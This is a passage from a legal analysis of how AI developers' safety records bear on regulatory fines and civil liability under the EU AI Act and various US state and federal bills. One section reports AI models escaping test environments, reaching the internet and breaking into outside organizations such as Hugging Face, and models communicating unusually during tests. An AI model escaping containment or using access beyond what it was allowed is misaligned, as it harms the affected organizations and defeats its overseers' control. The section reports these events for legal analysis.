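The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires companies to document their precautions in advance, as the GDPR does. Unlike the GDPR, it gives victims no right to compensation. A person harmed by an AI system can complain to a national authority under Article 85, but a claim for damages needs a basis in another law, such as product liability or national fault law.

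The records required by the AI Act matter mainly to regulators, who can fine a developer or order it to change or withdraw a product. They can also become evidence in a civil case, for example through the disclosure orders and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive.

Victims cannot count on getting the files from the regulator. A July 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office new powers over AI systems that developers build on their own models. The Office, a European Commission department that already supervised general-purpose models, may use what it collects under those powers only for the purposes of the Act. But it must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalty, which a victim's lawyer can read. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organizations have also been able to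 enforce the Act through collective lawsuits, although compensation still needs a basis in other law.

### Records for high-risk systems

The Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or grading exams, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under EU law.

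| Record | What it must contain | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the measures against them, and the reasons for accepting what remains | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Design, training data, test results and known limits | 10 years after release |
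| Quality management (Articles 17 and 18) | Written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reporting, and who is responsible for each | 10 years after release |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | An automatic record of events while the system runs | At least six months |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time victims have to sue. Under the new Product Liability Directive, they normally have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. By the time they sue, the log that could have shown a system's output to a patient may no longer exist. A careful developer would keep logs for longer, but must justify doing so under the GDPR if they contain personal data.

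None of the duties in the table applies yet. The amendments postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. A system already on the market by its start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A companion chatbot like the one in *Garcia* would usually fall outside both categories, so its developer might never have to keep these records.

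Under one of the new rules, whether a developer has breached the Act can depend on the precautions it took. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If the developer did not intend its system to produce such images, the ban applies only when they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". The developer of a general image generator can therefore defend itself by proving that its safeguards worked.

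This is close to a documentation defense for an irreversible harm, since nobody can retrieve an image that has spread online. But the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images and correct misuse that people observe or report. A developer that has published its model's weights can do little to correct misuse. It could argue instead that users had to make significant technical changes to produce the images, in which case the ban may not apply.

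### Records for the most capable models

General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

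Developers of AI models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, including by simulating attacks, and record the results. They must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its servers against theft and intrusion. Publishing a model as open source exempts its developer from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, sets deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. If criminals used a developer's model to shut down a hospital, the developer might have to report the incident before it understood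 what had gone wrong.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That makes prompt reporting safer, but the facts in a report could still help a victim prove that the developer had overlooked a danger. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists fines, restrictions on distribution and civil claims from affected users as risks of failing to report.

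### How a developer justifies a release under the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers may use other means to show that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers models with systemic risk, recognizes that adequate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

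Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing to release a model with strong hacking abilities. It would go through the following steps:

1. It writes a framework, a standing document that describes how it assesses risks, when it evaluates models and who makes the decisions.
2. It identifies the systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company describes how the harm might happen, for example a criminal group using the model to disable a hospital.
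3. It tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "high".
4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has set. These normally divide a risk into tiers of measurable ability and include a safety margin for errors in the tests.
5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and tests again, restricts access or does not release the model.
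6. It sends the AI Office a model report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that would stop being true.
7. It updates the report when something undermines those reasons. For its most capable models, it normally does so at least every six months.

The fourth step largely determines how useful the record will be later. One company might set its limit at completing a simulated attack on a corporate network in half of all attempts, then lower it to a quarter as a safety margin. A model like Kimi K3, which completed the attack in one of ten attempts, would pass. If another company set the limit at one in twenty, the same model would fail. The Code requires both companies to justify their criteria but does not set the limit.

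A report that follows every step therefore proves that the company had a process and applied it. In a negligence case over the hospital attack, a court could still ask whether a limit of one in four was reasonable, especially if small hospitals have weaker defenses than the simulated network. The sixth step might help the hospital. If the report stated that the release would stop being acceptable once criminals could cheaply remove the safeguards, and researchers published a way to do that in March, the company would have to explain why it had not acted by May.

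The Code could still raise the standard that courts expect. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a minimum standard for managing the risks of frontier models, and says it goes far beyond current industry practice. If most leading developers follow it, a company without an equivalent process will look careless by comparison. This effect would come from ordinary negligence law. Under the Act, a company can use the Code to show that it complied, but only an official European technical standard would create a presumption of compliance. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, but the 2026 amendments removed that power.

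### How prior care affects a fine

Prior care counts differently under the Act's two main provisions on fines. Article 99, which covers AI systems, treats negligence as one factor among many. When deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, a regulator considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organizational precautions the company had taken. It also considers how many people were affected and how badly, whether the company reported the breach itself, and what it did to reduce the harm. The last factor does little for a company whose AI has caused a death, so its earlier precautions matter more.

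Article 101 allows the Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the developer broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer that proves it was not negligent can therefore avoid the fine. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code.

| | AI systems (Article 99) | General-purpose models (Article 101) |
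|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the fine | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The Commission |
| Role of negligence | One factor in the decision | A condition of any fine |
| Usual maximum | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for misleading answers to the regulator | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

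The maximum fine for banned practices, including those covered by the new ban on sexual images, is higher, at €35 million or 7 percent. Smaller companies face lower limits.

The condition in Article 101 may protect few developers. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is largely a duty to take care, so a developer that breached it will usually have been careless as well. The defense is more plausible for a narrow failure, such as a report filed late because a reliable system broke down. If the EU's Court of Justice reads "negligently" as it did in *Deutsche Wohnen*, the defense will not succeed merely because managers did not know about the failure.

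Article 101 also gives developers a reason to keep honest records. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million for ignoring a systemic risk, and as much for giving the Commission a misleading account of its tests. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own".

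### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 20 will require a developer that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The developer must also inform the businesses that supply or use the system. National authorities can order the same steps. For general-purpose models, Article 93 already lets the Commission request safeguards, restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

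The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model can do both from its own servers. A developer that has published the weights can only stop its own distribution and notify others. The Act does not explain what recalling a model would mean when other people hold copies.

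The Commission would find it hard to justify fining a developer for failing to retrieve those copies, because failing to do the impossible is not negligence. It would have a stronger case if the developer had ignored the steps it could still take, or had been careless in publishing the weights. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither can retrieve copies of published weights, so a model report that relied on either one to justify publication would be defective.

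The rules also leave a gap when someone else modifies a developer's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so a person who does this and publishes the result may have no duty under these rules to document or withdraw anything.

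### The liability directive the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to connect the Act's duties with claims for damages. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims by businesses such as the hospital, which cannot use the Product Liability Directive.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care unless the company proved otherwise.

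Under the proposal's other presumption, a court would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the AI system's output. The claimant would have had to show that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove.

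Even if the hospital proved that a developer had skipped a required test for hacking ability, and that criminals had used the model's instructions to break in, it would still have to prove that the test would have changed the model's output. The directive could have relieved the hospital of that burden. But it would not have presumed that a cooperative developer was careless, so a convincing record of care would still have defeated the claim.

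The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the new Product Liability Directive and would add another layer of rules. Axel Voss, the German Member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal, arguing that companies would face different liability rules in each country.

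Those national rules now determine how much the Act's records matter in a fault claim. In France, breaking a legal duty is generally a fault in itself, though the victim must still prove damage and causation. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law meant to protect others. Once a claimant proves that the law was broken, the defendant often has to show why it was not at fault. Section 823(2) can also cover purely financial losses, which German negligence law otherwise rarely does.

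Courts have not yet settled which of the AI Act's duties protect individuals in this sense. A duty to reduce risks to health is a good candidate, more so than a duty to file paperwork with the AI Office. A developer with missing documents could argue that it broke only an administrative rule and that better paperwork would not have prevented the injury.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

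In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the hosting platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organizations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

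OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

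Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected any organizations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

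The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before their release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If the exemption covers that model, the Act may not have required OpenAI to assess the model's risks or keep any record of them.

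The Commission has several possible answers. Andrš argues that models a company uses only internally may still fall under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the safety organization Apollo Research, covers four readings of the Act that would support this and the objections to them. The Act's recitals exclude a developer's purely internal use of its own model only if that use does not affect people's rights, and a break-in at another organization may well affect them. Under the recitals, developers of models with systemic risk should also manage the risks throughout a model's life, which is hard to do if their duties begin only at release.

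The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the hacked systems were real. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The rules on putting an AI system into service for a company's own use also refer to use in the Union, so they may not cover a company that runs its tests entirely in the United States.

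The Commission's case would be stronger if it involved a model the company had already released, or a risk assessment that also covered released models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have disputed that the Act covers such failures.

It is also uncertain when the Act requires incident reports. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones.

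If the research exemption applies, a developer may lawfully lack the records the Act would otherwise require from the period when the harm occurred. The exemption protects it from a fine but leaves it without evidence for a civil case, and national fault law has no comparable exemption. Any records it did keep could also be used against it. OpenAI's team noticed unusual communication between models during tests in May but let the training continue, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). In a negligence case, a dated note of that observation would be strong evidence that the July break-in was foreseeable. Hugging Face has not publicly sought to hold OpenAI liable and has instead worked with it to repair the damage.

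## Statutes that would turn safety documents into a defense

The EU AI Act specifies which records developers must keep but leaves national courts to decide how those records affect a claim for damages. In the United States, several legislatures have tried to settle that question by statute. Their laws and bills use four designs, each giving the developer more protection than the last. The table applies them to the hospital in the opening example, assuming that the developer has every document the statute mentions but the hospital can prove that publishing the weights was careless.

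| Design | Effect of the developer's documents | Result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The jury weighs them with everything else | It wins |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer was careful, or its product sound, until the hospital disproves it | It wins if its evidence overcomes the presumption |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves that it met the statute's conditions | It loses |
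| Immunity | The developer owes nothing for the harms the statute covers | It loses unless an exception applies, such as recklessness |

The affirmative defense changes the case most, because the court asks only whether the developer met the conditions, not whether it was careless. A presumption of reasonable care adds little in an ordinary negligence case, where the plaintiff has to prove carelessness anyway. It helps more where the law would otherwise put the burden of proof on the developer, as California's rule on defective designs can.

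### Documents that serve only as evidence

California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they use recognized safety standards, but neither state gives developers a legal defense for doing so. A developer can show its disclosures to a jury in any kind of lawsuit, and the plaintiff can argue that the standards were too weak or that the developer ignored them.

In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc argues that following widely adopted standards could decide most strict liability cases about AI. That is too optimistic, because compliance rarely settled the cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed. In one of Fryc's own examples, *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), Tennessee's highest court upheld punitive damages against a carmaker that had met industry standards but did not warn buyers of a remaining danger it knew about.

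Colorado has moved from an affirmative defense to this weaker position. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act on May 14, 2026, before the original took effect. Accounts differ on whether the new law kept the defense, but the enacted text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains no such defense. It states twice that complying with the new rules is no defense to breaking any other law.

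The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A developer must tell the businesses that use its system what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limits are and how to monitor it. It must keep the supporting records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, but a company that broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly can lose that chance.

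A developer's documents can still limit its liability under Colorado law. In a discrimination suit, the developer is liable only to the extent that its customer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. A hiring tool's written description could therefore protect its developer from a claim about a landlord who used it to choose tenants. The statute does not change product liability law, so it would not help a developer facing a suit like Megan Garcia's.

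### Presumptions in product liability bills

On February 5, 2026, Mary Edly-Allen introduced SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), in the Illinois Senate, and Rachel Ventura introduced SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). The bills have the same operative text. They would let people and businesses sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about safety. The harms they cover include emotional distress and financial loss, for which ordinary negligence law often provides no compensation.

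In a suit under either bill, the court would presume that the product was not defective if the company had done all of the following:

- tested, evaluated and audited the system in line with best practice, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and documented the work;
- reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and considered alternatives;
- told business customers and consumers about those risks and what it had done about them;
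- kept a data sheet for the attorney general, covering the system's intended uses, its training data, the foreseeable risks, and the results of red-teaming, which means testing by simulated attack;
- assessed the product's effects on children's development, restricted access or content, and warned guardians, if people under 17 were likely to use it;
- put the information from the data sheet prominently in its terms and conditions.

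This list is demanding. For a company whose chatbot had injured a teenager, it would be a better test than whether the company had generally followed NIST guidance, because the company would have to produce its research on children specifically. The plaintiff could then rebut the presumption by proving that a safer design was feasible and would have kept the product useful to its legitimate users.

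The bills define an alternative design to include "product release", meaning how a company makes its product accessible. A plaintiff could therefore propose hosting the model as the safer design, an argument that ordinary product liability law leaves open.

Both bills also contain a second presumption that requires only a suitable risk management policy. It contradicts the first, because each applies "if and only if" its own conditions are met. Fryc reads the first presumption, which has the longer list of conditions, as meant for developers and the second as meant for businesses that use their systems. But the Illinois text grants both to the "deployer", defined as someone who uses or operates a system for others. A developer that hosts its own model fits that definition, but one that only publishes weights arguably does not, and could be sued under the bill without being able to use either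 presumption.

Other drafting errors would hurt plaintiffs. Read literally, the bills require a plaintiff to prove all three of the failures they list, in design, warnings and warranty, because "and" joins them. The plaintiff must also prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable unintended uses, which is what the developer would argue in its own defense. But the bills add to existing law instead of replacing it, so a plaintiff could generally avoid the presumptions by bringing an ordinary product liability claim.

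Fryc finds similar provisions in Maryland's HB 712 and Vermont's H 792. Washington's HB 2157, which covers automated decisions, would presume that a company had complied with the bill's rules if it followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

### Texas and Colorado's defenses against the attorney general

Texas gives AI companies stronger protection, but only against the state. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also bans certain sexual content. Only the attorney general can sue under the statute. Its defenses apply only to "an action under this section", so a developer could not use them against a grieving parent who sued for negligence or product liability.

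A company accused by the attorney general has several ways out:

1. It can correct the violation within 60 days of a written notice, and supply documents showing how it did so.
2. It benefits from a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care.
3. It is not liable if another person used its system in a prohibited way.
4. It is not liable if it discovered the violation through feedback, testing or state agency guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

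Fryc describes the Texas law as giving a defense to companies that comply with NIST's guidance, but the law's wording is narrower. The company must have discovered the violation in one of the listed ways, and first learning of it from the attorney general doesn't count, even if the company followed the guidance. A company whose own red team finds the violation can use the defense without having followed any framework.

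The presumption of reasonable care also protects companies less than it appears to, because most of the prohibitions require intent. If an attorney general can prove that a company meant its chatbot to encourage suicide, the same proof shows that the company did not take reasonable care. A company that was only careless has not violated those prohibitions, so it does not need the presumption. Records of tests and safeguards against self-harm are useful mainly as evidence that the company did not intend to encourage it.

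The statute leaves open how the 60-day cure period applies after an irreversible harm. Because it lets a company cure "the violation" rather than the injury, a company could argue that redesigning its chatbot within 60 days was a cure, even though a user had died. The attorney general could point to the separate penalty for violations that a court considers uncurable, which is $80,000 to $200,000 each, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for curable ones. If the company's reading is right, it would owe no penalty for the death under this law.

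The Colorado General Assembly's original law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required more. It covered algorithmic discrimination, such as a loan-scoring system that treats one ethnic group unfairly. To use its affirmative defense, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. The company also had to comply with both NIST's framework and ISO 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one approved by the attorney general.

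This defense, too, applied only in cases the attorney general brought, and the Act expressly preserved claims under other laws. The requirement to cure the violation makes sense for a scoring system, which a company can correct before it assesses more applicants. It would have worked poorly for published weights, because the company can correct only its own copy. The state replaced the Act before it took effect, so no company could use the defense.

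### Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbor and its imitators

The main American precedent for a documentation defense against private plaintiffs is Ohio's Data Protection Act, a cybersecurity law that took effect in November 2018. It gives a business a complete defense to customers' tort claims that poor security let hackers steal their personal data, provided the business had a written cybersecurity program and followed it. The program must reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 standards. It must also suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of better protection. When a framework changes, the business has a year to update its program.

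The Ohio defense does not cover claims for breach of contract. The legislature also stated that it was not setting a minimum standard, so a business without such a program is not liable for that reason alone.

Other states borrowed the idea but often gave businesses less, or asked for less in return:

| State and year | What the business gains | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A complete defense to tort claims over a data breach | It must have followed a written program based on a recognized framework |
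| Utah, 2021 | A similar defense | Fails if the business knew of the threat that caused the breach and did not act in reasonable time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Fails if the business was grossly negligent or acted willfully |
| Iowa, 2023 | A defense similar to Ohio's | It must have followed a written program based on a recognized framework |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions over cybersecurity incidents | Fails after gross negligence or willful misconduct; requires no security program |
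| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | It must have had a suitable security program |

Utah's exception would be the most relevant to a developer that publishes a model with a known weakness. A business loses the defense if it had actual notice of the danger and failed to take known remedial steps. A risk assessment meant to improve security does not by itself count as notice. A similar clause in an AI statute could encourage developers to look for problems without protecting those that found a specific danger and did nothing about it.

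After eight years, no business appears to have won a reported decision by proving the Ohio defense. Data breach suits tend to end early because the court finds no concrete injury or the parties settle. A judge can rarely decide whether a security program conformed to a framework until both sides have exchanged evidence. The defense may still reduce settlements, but the parties seldom disclose why they agreed on a sum. Ohio's experience therefore gives legislators little basis for predicting what a similar AI law would do.

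Some cybersecurity frameworks contain specific controls that an expert can check, such as requiring a second form of identification at login. By contrast, NIST's AI framework leaves such choices to the company, so the company can claim conformity more easily and a court will find the claim harder to test.

An Ohio hospital might use the cybersecurity defense itself while suing the AI developer. If criminals used the model to steal patient records, the patients could sue the hospital for poor security, and the hospital could cite its written cybersecurity program as a defense. The developer would have no such defense against the hospital's claim, because that claim would be about the release of a model, not a failure to protect personal data.

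### Certification by an outside body

A legislature could have an outside expert body decide in advance whether a company deserves protection, instead of asking a court to compare the company's documents with a framework. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system of this kind. The government would authorize and oversee several private bodies with different approaches. A developer that joined would have to show one of them that it met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, it would be protected from tort claims over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

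That protection could defeat the claim in the hospital's case, because the criminals misused the model. It would be a weaker defense against a parent whose child had talked to a chatbot as the company invited him to. Ball's basic scheme would exclude civil rights and consumer protection claims, as well as physical products such as self-driving cars.

Ball's main argument for private bodies is that AI changes too fast for a conventional regulator. He would have them oversee the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, because a rule tied to one model can go out of date within months. The risk is that developers would choose the least demanding certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on the government being willing to discipline a certifier that developers liked.

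Ball also acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor for illicit use, one of the safeguards he lists, and cannot guarantee several others. He does not settle what a certifier should do about this. It could refuse to certify open releases above a certain level of ability, or demand much stronger evidence before publication.

California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, which would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* explains that these organizations had to be financially independent and would have served three-year terms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the benefit for certified developers as civil immunity, while the law firm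 Pillsbury calls it an affirmative defense to certain civil claims. Either would have protected developers far more than a rule that only let them show the certificate to a jury.

The bill changed considerably before it passed. The version the legislature approved on August 30, 2026 directs the state to create a framework for designating "independent verification organizations", according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. These organizations assess whether safeguards work as intended. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, sponsored the bill. The bill became law on September 9, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

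Verification would be a defense only if the final statute made it one. Otherwise, a favorable assessment is evidence of reasonable care, probably more persuasive than the developer's own report because outsiders wrote it. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* notes that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program for similar organizations in 2026.

### Immunity under Illinois SB 3444

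Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given developers the broadest protection. Under its central provision, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions. The wording does not distinguish between the attorney general and private plaintiffs, or between negligence and strict liability.

Only large developers could use the defense. The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which it defines as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

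A critical harm must involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that took place without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person committed it. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, lists the creation of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill's text a weapon counts only if the harm reaches one of the thresholds.

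The hospital could still sue, because its losses would fall well short of $1 billion and the criminals directed the attack themselves. But if an AI agent attacked a chemical plant on its own initiative, the people it seriously injured could each sue the developer for carelessness if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100 and the developer had met the bill's conditions.

If no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes, as a defender of the bill might argue, that could justify limiting damages, but not removing liability altogether at the threshold. When Congress limited the liability of nuclear plant operators in 1957, it also arranged to pay victims. SB 3444 has no insurance requirement or compensation fund.

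Under the bill, a developer loses its immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a plaintiff would look for proof that managers knew of the danger. The best evidence would be an internal warning they had dismissed. A developer that carelessly failed to run an important test would be much more likely to keep its immunity, since it might never have learned of the danger. The bill does not specify which side has the burden of proof on recklessness.

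**The protocol.** Before release, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol on its website and follow it. The protocol has to summarize how the developer:

- tests for foreseeable critical harms;
- sets thresholds for critical risk and might respond when a model reaches them;
- reduces the risks and checks that its measures work;
- uses outside assessors, if it does;
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
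- monitors models that it runs itself and responds to harm;
- decides when a model needs further assessment.

No clause requires the tests to be good, the thresholds to be low or the measures to be reasonable. A company that promised little and kept its promise would meet this condition.

The developer must follow the protocol only "prior to the release". This limit suits published weights, since the developer can prevent harm only before releasing them, but it makes little sense for a hosted model. The developer could describe an excellent monitoring system in its protocol, neglect it after release, and keep its immunity unless the neglect was reckless.

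At release, the developer must also publish a transparency report that names the model, summarizes the developer's assessment results, and describes how the developer addressed the risks it found. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The redactions must be "appropriate" and "necessary", but no regulator reviews them, so a court might learn years later that the developer had removed the most important test result.

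A developer needs neither document if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference, in abilities or in the risk of critical harm, between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This exemption spares companies from repeating their work for minor updates, but it depends on what the developer expects, and new abilities can surprise developers. A company could release a model without testing it, find that it was far better than its predecessor at designing pathogens, and still claim immunity if its original expectation had been reasonable.

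A developer that has produced a similar protocol can also qualify under the Illinois Act by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal agreement must let the government publish information about its evaluations of released models, but the model does not have to pass any test. A developer that complies with another state's substantially similar safety framework also counts as complying with the Illinois Act, so a company that already had to follow California's rules might gain immunity in Illinois without taking any extra precaution.

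Deemed compliance covers the whole subsection that grants the immunity, including the condition that the developer was not reckless. A court would probably not conclude that signing an agreement with an agency excuses recklessness, but the wording lets a defendant argue that it does.

### Who supported SB 3444

OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. According to Tolomia, Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

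Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic instead supported a bill that would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain injuries to children.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable regardless of their state of mind. That rule is strict liability, which American courts have yet to apply to frontier AI. The bar was low even by the weaker standard of negligence, because the bill would have protected plainly careless developers. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers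 almost complete protection from claims over extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

OpenAI changed its position in May 2026, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had supported the bill's contribution to a coordinated approach to safety but had stayed silent on the safe harbor, and that some people took this silence for an endorsement. Transformer, which obtained the testimony, also reported that the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

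The explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which does not require any developer to publish a protocol or a transparency report. Publishing them is only a condition for immunity, so without the immunity almost nothing in the bill would have made anyone safer. The bill stalled in the Senate later that month. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

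### Federal proposals

The closest federal counterpart is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use AI in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training, performance and limits, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new failure. A developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct.

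Under the RISE Act, if a doctor relies on a model that recommends a fatal dose, the patient's family would normally have to sue the doctor, who could have read about the model's limits and checked the answer. This is better than SB 3444 because the documents reach someone who can use them to prevent the injury. But as Selbst observed of such tools, a doctor often cannot tell which recommendation is wrong, so the family might have no claim against either the doctor, who was not careless, or the developer, who was immune. The bill would not affect the hospital's claim over a criminal attack, or a claim by a teenager's parents against a companion chatbot.

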